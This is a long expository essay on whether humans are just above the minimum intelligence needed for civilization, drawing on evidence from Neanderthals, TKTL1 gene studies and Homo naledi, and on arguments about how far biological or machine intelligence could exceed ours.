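Some researchers still think that Neanderthals and modern humans thought differently. Brain size can't be the reason, as *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind* (2023) points out, but their brains had different shapes. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) cites several studies that found the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is larger in living people than in Neanderthals. Part of the difference arises soon after birth. The cerebellum contributes to language as well as movement, and it has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Nobody knows how much a smaller cerebellum would have limited a Neanderthal.

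The best-known psychological proposal is that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, improved in *Homo sapiens* in particular. *Cognitive Archeology and the Attentional System* (2023) describes this proposal and notes that toolmaking, navigation and storing food all rely on working memory. Inhibition, the ability to hold back an impulse, also relies on it. Inhibition would matter for farming, since a hungry farmer has to keep next year's seed instead of eating it.

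Thomas Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Frederick Coolidge argued in 2016 against the claim that Neanderthals were indistinguishable from us. According to *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* (2020), Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London once saw a major gap in behaviour between Neanderthals and us, and still sees one, though he thinks recent finds have narrowed it. The same article criticizes much of the field for assuming that our ancestors must have been superior because they survived.

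The argument from working memory has a similar weakness. It relies on behaviour found only in the record of modern humans, but much of that behaviour appears late. According to *On the antiquity of language*, modern humans took more than 150,000 years to produce the culture they later brought to Europe, although they may have lived alongside Neanderthals in the Near East for about 50,000 of those years. If early *Homo sapiens* could lack this behaviour without having poor working memory, so could Neanderthals.

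Studies of artefacts also cannot establish how similar two species' minds were, whether their tools match or differ. Researchers have scanned people's brains while they made stone tools, but, as *From fossils to mind* (2023) observes, those are present-day brains. A Neanderthal might have made the same tool using different mental processes.

### The TKTL1 experiment

Genes might reveal a difference between modern and archaic humans (Neanderthals and their Asian relatives, the Denisovans) that artefacts can't. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* (2022) reports just under 100 differences in the amino acids of their proteins, and about 30,000 differences in DNA that does not code for proteins. One of the amino acid differences is in the protein encoded by the gene *TKTL1*, where nearly everyone alive has arginine at a position where archaic humans had lysine.

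In 2022 Pinson and colleagues reported that this single change had a large effect on how the brain makes neurons. They put the modern version into the developing brains of mice and ferrets. They also edited the archaic version into organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Tissue with the modern version had more basal radial glia, which are fetal brain cells that produce neurons, and it made more neurons. When the team disrupted the gene in human fetal tissue, the number of basal radial glia fell. They suggested that the change had helped the frontal lobe to expand.

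The experiment measured cells early in development, not adult brains or thought, and organoids lack much of the variety of cells in a real brain. A few living people still carry the archaic version of the gene, so Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*) could check the effect in adults. They searched the DNA of about 450,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found 62 carriers. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the 16 men among them had no modern copy to compensate.

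Molz and colleagues compared brain scans of five unrelated carriers, four of them men, with scans of 2,145 similar people who had only the modern version. The area and thickness of the carriers' frontal lobes fell mostly within the middle half of the range. The team also compared the qualifications of nine male carriers with those of other men, and four of the nine had a university degree.

These samples are too small to exclude a moderate effect. The average of five people has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations, so a true reduction of one standard deviation would be barely detectable. Four graduates out of nine is compatible with an underlying rate from about 14 to 79 per cent. Volunteers for such studies are also not typical of the population. Molz and colleagues accept that they could have missed a modest effect, and that other processes might compensate for the change as the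 brain grows. But the results count against the idea that this mutation alone determined whether a mind was capable of civilization.

Other single changes have attracted similar attention. *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors* (2022) reports that dividing cells in the developing brain make fewer chromosome errors in modern humans than in Neanderthals. But the list of candidates is shrinking. Molz and colleagues examined 37 other positions where researchers had thought all living people shared the modern version, and found someone with the archaic version at 17. Jakobsson and colleagues note that some variants affecting neuron development, once thought universal in humans, vary a great deal in some populations. A difference in ability could still come from thousands of small changes acting together, many of them outside the genes, and nobody can yet add up their effects.

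### *Homo naledi*, a small-brained test case

If complex behaviour doesn't require a large brain, the intelligence needed to build a civilization might be far below ours. *Homo naledi* is the most discussed example. Explorers found its remains in 2013 in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa. The fossils are 241,000 to 335,000 years old, from a time when early *Homo sapiens* was already living in Africa. Cofran and colleagues give its brain volume as 465 to 610 cm³, about the size of a gorilla's.

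The frontal part of that brain looks surprisingly modern. Cofran and colleagues, working from casts of the inside of the skull, describe a heavily folded surface and an enlarged area that is active in living people during both speech and stone toolmaking. They caution that the enlargement might only reflect how the brain sat above the eye sockets. The finger bones suggest regular use of stone tools, but researchers have found no clear stone industry in the cave. The team thinks it is too early to credit *Homo naledi* with any of the African tools of the period.

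The boldest claims about *Homo naledi* concern how it treated its dead. In *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, Berger, Makhubela and colleagues argue that some bodies lay in pits that other members of the species had dug and filled. Parts of the skeletons were still joined, which suggests that sediment covered the bodies before the flesh decayed, and the team rules out that mud slumped over them. The paper first appeared in 2023 in eLife, a journal that publishes its reviewers' comments, and the first reviewers found the evidence inadequate. One of them wanted the team to start by assuming that sediment had covered the bodies naturally.

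Reviewers disagreed about the final version, published in 2025. One had objected that the first version did not reconstruct how the bodies decayed and the bones shifted, but changed their mind once Berger and colleagues did this. Another remained unconvinced because nobody knows how the bodies reached the chamber. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin* (Fuentes and colleagues, 2025) describes members of the species carrying their dead through more than 80 metres of difficult passages. But earlier work by members of the same team suggested that an opening in the roof of another chamber once gave an easier route, with a climb of about five metres. An easier route would make it less remarkable that bodies reached the chamber, but would not explain the pits.

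The evidence for art is much weaker. Berger, Hawks and colleagues (2025), in *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings*, describe crossed lines on a cave wall near the remains. They attribute the lines to *Homo naledi* because they have found no trace of any other hominin in that part of the cave. Nobody has dated the lines, and the age in the title is that of the bones. One reviewer thought natural causes could just as easily have made the marks, and would accept the finding only as possible, not probable. Another called the claims premature and speculative.

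In a June 2026 study, the molecular scientist Palesa Madupe and her colleagues tested tooth enamel from 20 *Homo naledi* individuals for a protein that only males produce, and found it in none (Hunt 2026, *The most controversial fossil site in human evolution*, CNN). If males and females were equally likely to end up in the cave, the chance that all 20 would be female is about one in a million. Berger takes the result as a sign that *Homo naledi* buried its dead separately by sex. But some of the 20 may have been males who lacked the protein. Some living males have lost the gene for it, and Technology Networks' *Ancient Proteins Suggest Female-Only Homo Naledi Burial Group* explains that the loss could have spread through an isolated population. Even if all 20 were female, that alone would not show that anyone had buried them.

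If *Homo naledi* did bury its dead, that would weaken the link between brain size and behaviour. John Hawks, a member of the team, said that a brain's structure matters more than its size (Mahon, 2023, *Archaeologists uncover evidence of intentional burial, cave engravings by early human ancestor*). Such burials would not lower the threshold for civilization to 500 cm³, because burying a body takes much less planning and accumulated knowledge than running a farm. They would also weaken one of the arguments for Neanderthals, because if a hominin with a gorilla-sized brain could dig graves, Neanderthal graves would no longer be good evidence of a nearly human mind.

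### How far this narrows the threshold

*Homo erectus* is the best lower limit. It had many warm intervals and a vast range in which to start a civilization, but it probably was not capable of doing so. By Tattersall's averages, its brain was 371 cm³, or three standard deviations, smaller than that of living people. If brain volume were a fair measure of ability, the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap, which is three times as wide as the minimum claim allows. *Homo heidelbergensis* would be a much sharper test, since its brain was only 0.8 standard deviations smaller than ours. Proof that it was incapable would place the threshold within the margin the claim allows, but nobody has good enough evidence for that.

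Neanderthals can't narrow the gap from below, because no one has shown that they were less intelligent than we are. But if they were capable of civilization, they could still count against the claim that humans are the least intelligent species that could have built one. Their ancestors separated from ours about 600,000 years ago, and an ability both branches had may have come from their common ancestor. In that case, the delay before farming would be about 588,000 years, long enough for brains to grow by about 176 cm³, or 1.4 standard deviations, even at the lower of the two growth rates calculated earlier.

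The two branches might instead have become capable separately. Brains grew in both after the split, and fastest of all in Neanderthals, so parallel evolution is more plausible here than for the peoples who invented farming. If so, our ancestors could have become capable as late as the minimum claim requires, even if Neanderthals did too.

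## From the minimum for civilization to the range of possible intelligence

Even if studies of extinct hominins had shown that humans are only just intelligent enough to build a civilization, they would not have shown that intelligence far above ours is possible, because a species could be near both the minimum for civilization and the upper limit of intelligence.

An aeroplane has two limits of this kind. Below a certain speed its wings can't hold it up, and above a higher speed the airflow over them becomes dangerous. An airliner at low altitude can fly just above the lower limit and still be hundreds of km/h below the upper one. The U-2 spy plane cruised in air so thin that its two limits were only about 20 km/h apart. A pilot who knows only that she is close to the lower limit can't tell how much faster she could safely fly.

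### The missing premise

To get from the minimum claim to the headroom claim, its defenders have to add that the highest possible intelligence lies far above what civilization requires. If we call the distance between those two levels the range, then

headroom = range − overshoot,

where the overshoot is how far humans stand above the threshold. The minimum claim limits the overshoot to about one standard deviation of human ability. If the range is three standard deviations, that leaves headroom of at least two, whereas an overshoot of 2.5 would leave only half of one. If the range is 100, even an overshoot of ten would leave 90. So the minimum claim matters to the headroom claim mainly if the range is small. If the range is very large, there is plenty of room above us whether or not we are near the minimum.

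The size of the range depends on which upper limit we mean. Bostrom's remark is about biological species, while Technically Exists refers to the laws of physics, which might permit far more intelligence than any animal could have. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several other limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Intelligence might also stop rising at a much lower level, because energy runs out or the best possible silicon chip falls well short of what physics allows.

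*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places machine intelligence on a continuum whose upper end is an idealized agent called Universal AI. Theorists understand this agent well, but no physical computer could run it, so the theory does not establish how close a real mind could come to it.

Some tasks have almost no range of possible skill. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and nobody, however intelligent, can do better. Weather forecasting has more room for improvement, but improvements are hard to achieve. If small errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

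### Would it be a coincidence?

Technically Exists supports the missing premise by arguing that the minimum intelligence for civilization and the maximum possible intelligence are unlikely to be at the same level if nothing connects them. The minimum depends on the requirements of farming and town life, while the maximum depends on physics. Similarly, Yudkowsky knows of no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just past the human level.

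This is a good argument for some room above the threshold, but it can't show how much. A limit 20 per cent above the threshold would avoid the coincidence just as well as a limit a thousand times higher.

The strength of the argument also depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose the highest possible intelligence is equally likely to lie anywhere between the threshold and *R* times the threshold. The probability that it lies within 10 per cent of the threshold is then 0.1/(*R* − 1), which is 20 per cent if *R* is 1.5 but only 0.01 per cent if *R* is 1,000. So the coincidence is very improbable only if we already think that intelligence far above the threshold may be possible.

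### Does civilization stop evolution?

The coincidence argument fails if something ties the two levels together, and the writer James Miles thinks something does. His essay for Philosophy Now describes two ceilings on intelligence. The lower one applies to animals without language. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, so they can live only in small groups. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred.

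Humans got past this ceiling when their brains became complex enough to share ideas, because shared ideas could hold together groups of thousands of strangers. But Miles argues that from then on, culture determined how people lived, and natural selection no longer favoured greater intelligence. He expects any other species that reached this point to stop there too, so intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

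Miles's history is similar to the one behind the minimum claim. In the earlier comparison with a reservoir, the top of the dam is both the lowest level at which water spills and the highest level it reaches. But a pump could raise water well above the dam. Miles limits his claim to the intelligence that the universe can produce naturally, so his argument gives no reason why engineers couldn't produce greater intelligence, in brains or in machines.

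His limit on natural evolution is doubtful too. Ancient DNA shows that genetic variants linked to higher test scores became more common after farming began, and people in large societies still have different numbers of children, so selection can still act. Another species could also overshoot the minimum for civilization by more than we did.

Maynard Smith's view that language separates humans from all other primates also allows for intelligence greater than ours. Nearly everyone has language, yet people differ greatly in what they can learn and discover, so having language evidently doesn't set a single level of ability.

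### How far could human genes go?

The most able people are direct evidence that a human brain can exceed our species' average intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who impressed even other leading scientists. His scientific output was far more than twice an average person's, but his brain seems to have been less than twice the average size.

Hsu (2014), a physicist, argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that genes already present in the population could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person. He assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their small effects simply add up. The number of helpful variants a person carries then has a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100. If von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, he had about 600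 more helpful variants than the average person. Someone with all the helpful variants would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

We wouldn't expect to have met such a person, because so many helpful variants almost never occur together by chance. If about 100 billion people have ever lived and ability follows a normal curve, the most able person would be only about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. The lack of anyone far beyond von Neumann is therefore no evidence that such ability is biologically impossible for humans.

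The figure of 100 is probably too high, even if Hsu's other assumptions are right. It applies to a population in which the average person carries the unhelpful version of half the variants. In one of Hsu's own examples, the average person carries it for only a tenth of them, or 1,000 variants, and the standard deviation is about 30 variants. Replacing all 1,000 would add 33 standard deviations. The number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it from the DNA of several thousand people and the signal was weaker than the random noise in his data. But the possible gain grows only with the square root of the number of variants, so even a quarter as many would leave 17 standard deviations.

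A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes the effects keep adding up. Hsu's estimate for height was about the same as for intelligence. A man 33 standard deviations above average height, at 7 cm each, would be about four metres tall. The tallest man on record reached 2.72 metres, needed leg braces and died at 22. A body would fail in many ways before it reached four metres, and a brain might also fail before intelligence increased by as many standard deviations.

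Hsu replies by citing animal and plant breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and the least oil differ by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay nearly one a day. These cases show that selection can move a trait far outside its natural range. But farmers feed and protect their animals, and laying so many eggs weakens hens' bones because the shells use calcium from their skeletons. It is reasonable to think that human biology allows people more intelligent than anyone who has lived, but not to rely on a figure of 30 or 100 standard deviations.

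### Where human brains fall short

Machines, or heavily redesigned brains, would not have to work within the limits of human biology. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* contrasts how highly intelligent we look beside other animals with where we would fall on a scale from zero to what is physically possible. Several features of the brain suggest that we would not be near the top of that scale.

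One is speed. A neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after it fires, so it can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. A computer processor performs billions of operations a second, one after another. A human mind that ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Yudkowsky doesn't think speed alone would amount to superintelligence, and he points out that humans didn't come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons. A scientist who thought faster would still have to wait just as long for a crop to grow or a chemical to react.

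Machines can also exceed the human brain in size and power. The brain runs on about 15 watts, and the need for food and the difficulty of childbirth limited its growth, but a machine can be as large as a building. A computer that uses a megawatt draws as much power as almost 70,000 brains, which is about 16 doublings. The gain in ability depends on how much each doubling adds. If each adds a tenth of a standard deviation, the total is 1.6 standard deviations, which is less than the difference between many living people, but if each adds a whole standard deviation, the total is 16.

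Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic case an "intelligence fizzle", in which steady gains in ability require exponentially more computing power. He argues that human evolution counts against it, because our ancestors became much more intelligent without their brains growing a hundred times larger. But if most of that improvement came from better wiring, as he believes, we can't infer from it how much more hardware alone would add.

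The brain's procedures also seem to leave room for improvement. Yudkowsky's simplest example is that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though the task takes only nine single-digit multiplications and some addition. The same brain can recognize a face in a fraction of a second. The main difficulty in multiplying is remembering the intermediate results.

He also mentions the Wason selection task, a well-known test of logic. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. They do much better when the same puzzle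 is about checking whether people drinking beer are old enough, so they can do the logic but don't reliably apply it to unfamiliar material.

These failures make it hard to believe that the brain's design is close to the best possible. But they are a poor measure of how much a better design would achieve, since people already work around many of them with pencil and paper or computers. A mathematician who could multiply large numbers in her head would save some time, but she might not prove better theorems.

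### Do greater abilities have hidden costs?

Psychologists who study drugs meant to sharpen thinking have asked why, if better memory and attention are so useful, we haven't already evolved them. Part of their answer is that having more of a mental trait can make people perform worse. For example, a forager might pick a share 1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*) of the berries on a bush in *t* minutes, then need five minutes to walk to the next bush. She collects the most fruit per minute if she moves on after about 2.9 minutes. If she concentrated on each bush for ten minutes, she would collect 36 per cent less per minute.

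Experiments with drugs that strengthen attention, such as modafinil and amphetamines, show a similar pattern. The drugs often help people who initially perform poorly, while people who already perform well gain little or get worse.

This is good evidence against simply increasing one trait, but it doesn't show that intelligence has reached its limit. A more intelligent berry picker would judge better when to leave each bush, or find a shorter path between bushes, rather than stay longer at every one. The psychologists who make the argument accept that the human mind is not optimal and could improve.

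Greater ability in one area might also impair another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii had trouble recognizing faces because he noticed every change of expression, and each one made the face look different. If all mental abilities conflicted in this way, nobody could be much better than we are at everything.

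In general, though, people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, as Hsu notes. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports the same pattern across species and infers that there are few trade-offs between abilities. That inference goes a little too far. Rich people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, even though they can't spend the same money on both. Similarly, a species whose brain has more resources might be better than another at everything and still have to divide those resources between memory and attention. The pattern does show that several abilities can rise together, which is what the headroom claim requires.

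Some of the trade-offs that limit human intelligence would also apply to a mind without a human body. *Beyond Comorbidity* separates trade-offs over limited resources from conflicts in which improving one trait damages another, as when harder bones become more brittle. A machine with a larger power supply would escape many of the resource limits. But any mind has to decide when to stop searching and act, and one that stored every detail might still find it hard to pick out what matters.

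### Why don't whales have larger brains?

Another argument for a nearby limit is that whales have not evolved much larger brains, even though these would need little extra energy. A common formula based on body weight estimates that a 40-tonne sperm whale uses about 9,600 watts at rest. Even if its brain tissue used energy as fast as ours, the brain would account for only about 1 per cent of that, compared with 20 per cent in humans. Doubling the brain's size would add only another 1 per cent. If larger brains continued to make animals more intelligent, and more intelligence continued to be useful, we might expect whales to have evolved them.

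Elephants support the argument less than they seem to. They have about three times as many neurons as humans and are not more intelligent in any way we can recognize, but nearly all those neurons are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex, the part of the brain that matters most for reasoning, has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

The whale argument also fails to distinguish two kinds of return that Yudkowsky separates. A larger brain might make an animal much more intelligent without helping it leave more offspring. A much more intelligent whale would still have no hands to build with, and whales may already be intelligent enough to catch squid. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, a review of research on animals, predicts that better mental performance will help some animals reproduce and hinder others. If natural selection did little to favor more intelligent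 whales, we can learn almost nothing from their brains about what larger brains could do.

Greater intelligence may not require a larger brain either. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that a species can gain new mental abilities by reusing existing parts of the brain, without more tissue or energy. Size may even become a disadvantage in a brain made of neurons. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a much larger brain would take longer to coordinate its parts. Electronic signals are more than a million times faster, so a machine could be vastly larger before it had the same problem.

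### Machines that outperform people

AI systems now outperform people on many particular tasks, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats as proof that human ability is not a ceiling for those tasks. Genewein and colleagues list a 2025 system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and 2026 results including a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Specialists had worked in these fields for years, so people had clearly not reached the limit of what was possible. But outperforming people on particular tasks does not establish greater general intelligence. A widely used measure from the research organization METR is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Ord argues that even if that length became infinite, it would show only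 that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, continuing to learn after training, or being creative. Much recent progress has also come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord thinks progress may level off where no such check exists.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, because a machine would need a model of systems that mathematics can't adequately describe. The essay discusses the usual objection that brains are physical systems and a computer could in principle reproduce whatever they do. If the essay is right, it rules out one way of exceeding human intelligence but not better brains, so the headroom claim could still be true of biology.

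### Could machines exceed us by more than we exceed apes?

Some people expect machines to far surpass us. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. It also quotes the view that debates about machines surpassing us are sterile, because we can't compute an upper limit on machine intelligence. Even if humans are the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization, that doesn't tell us the upper limit.

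For example, suppose that chimpanzees are 10 units below the threshold for civilization and humans are 1 unit above it. Humans exceed chimpanzees by 11 units, so a machine would have to be more than 12 units above the threshold to exceed us by a wider margin. The minimum claim supports only the 1-unit figure for humans. We can't infer from it how far below the threshold chimpanzees are or how far above it a machine could be.

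We also need a scale on which we can compare the two gaps. Ord explains the difficulty with chess ratings. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times better odds of winning. Another measure, which Ord considers more fundamental, gives each player a strength proportional to those odds. The table compares a weak, a middling and a strong player, with strengths of 1, 10 and 100. Its last row shows how often each would beat an opponent with a strength of 1, ignoring draws.

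| Measure | Gap between weak and middling | Gap between middling and strong |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 400 points | 400 points |
| Strength | 9 | 90 |
| Share of games won | 41 percentage points | 8 percentage points |

On the first measure, the upper gap is equal to the lower one. On the second it is ten times as large, and on the third about a fifth as large. All three measures describe the same players correctly. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so saying that a machine is further above us than we are above apes has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

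If the minimum claim is true, comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees is a misleading way to compare their abilities. Humans have been to the moon, but the difference in achievements may come largely from a threshold that we have crossed. A machine that exceeded us in ability by as much as we exceed chimpanzees might produce a much smaller difference in achievements, unless there is another threshold above us for it to cross.
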